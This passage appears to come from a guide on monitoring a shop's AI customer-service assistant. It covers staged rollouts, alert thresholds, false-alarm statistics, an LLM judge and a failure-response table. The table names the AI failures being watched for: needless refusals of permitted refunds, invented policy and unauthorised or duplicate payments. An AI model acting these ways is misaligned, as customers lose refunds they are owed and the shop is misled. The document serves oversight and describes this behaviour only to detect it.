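Before each change to the model, prompt, search or tools, the team runs the old and new versions on the same fixed test questions and recent conversations. If the new version passes, 5% of customers get it first. The software randomly assigns each customer to one version and keeps her on it, so she doesn't get contradictory advice. The team compares the versions over the same days to avoid mistaking the effects of a busy sale week for a regression.

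If the new version fails 8% of the time instead of 4%, running it on 5% of traffic for two days gives an 88% chance of detecting the increase from the judge's flags. In those two days it gives about 40 more bad answers than the old version would have, compared with about 400 more on the first day of a full release. Detecting a rise from 4% to 5% with 90% probability takes about a week at 25% of traffic.

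These figures depend on the judge making the same errors on both versions, and Fiedler's biology example shows that this assumption is risky. Before going beyond 25%, reviewers should read about 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations from the new version. After the full release, the shop can keep 5% of customers on the old version for two more weeks. This comparison is enough to detect a rise in reopened cases from 3% to 4%, which no test before the release could measure.

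### Alert thresholds and false alarms

Suppose the shop tracks ten measures separately for full-price and sale goods, or twenty in all. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm per day and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Staff who get a false alarm on most days will soon stop investigating alarms.

As with tests of many slices, the team can divide the 5% by the number of measures. Each measure then has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one on a given day falls to about 5%. Correlation between the measures can't raise that chance above 5%. The team would still have false alarms on about 18 days a year. A limit of 0.05% per measure reduces this to about four days.

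The team should set thresholds from ordinary days, because traffic varies more than it would from random sampling alone. Suppose the flagged share averaged 8.2% over eight uneventful weeks, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between days. A false-alarm rate of 0.25% then puts the threshold 2.81 standard deviations above the average, at 9.6%. If the true failure rate doubled, the flagged share would rise to about 11.4%, and the alarm would almost certainly go off the same day. The fault in sale goods would raise the overall share to only 9.5%, which would probably not trigger the alarm, so that slice needs its own threshold.

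Checking more often creates more false alarms. When Li reran a standard test after every new observation, it gave a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on the other. Li's alternative works like a series of bets that scores have shifted, starting with a stake of 1 and placing one bet on each observation. If nothing has changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team looks.

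Some failures don't need a statistical threshold. One duplicate refund justifies stopping the refund tool, because the same fault could repeat hundreds of times within an hour.

A participant in the NIST workshops said it was often unclear what to do once monitoring found an anomaly, so the plan names a response for each alert. The "daily limit" in the table is the threshold with a 0.25% chance of a false alarm.

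| Failure | Measure | Sample | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong policy | Code compares the decision with the order record | Every decision, by slice | Daily limit | Check which policy page the search returned, undo the latest change, correct affected decisions |
| Invented policy or misleading reply | LLM judge compares the reply with the current policy | Every conversation, by slice | 9.6% flagged overall; separate daily limit for each slice | Rescore the labelled set, then read 50 flagged conversations |
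| Needless refusal | Code finds refusals that the policy doesn't support; reviewers read handovers | Every refusal; 50 handovers a week | Daily limit; more than 10 unnecessary handovers | Offer the refunds, then test the instructions on when to decline |
| Wrong tool action | Code compares promises with payments | Every promise and payment | One duplicate or unauthorised payment; daily limit for missing refunds | Turn off the refund tool and send cases to staff |
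| Failure that nobody foresaw | Human review | 250 flagged and 250 unflagged conversations a week | Three similar cases in a week | Write a new criterion and apply it to old replies |
| Harm that appears later | Reopened cases, reversed decisions, refused parcels | Every case for 14 days | Daily limit | Read the traces and add the cases to the test set |
| Changed judge | Judge rescores the labelled conversations | All 1,000, daily | Newly flagged good answers exceed newly cleared ones by 15, or the reverse | Stop using the daily estimate until the team has measured the judge's error rates again |
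| Service fault | Latency, errors and cost | Every request | Refund-tool errors above 2%; cost per conversation up or down by 20% | Alert the engineer on duty and check for a switch to another model |
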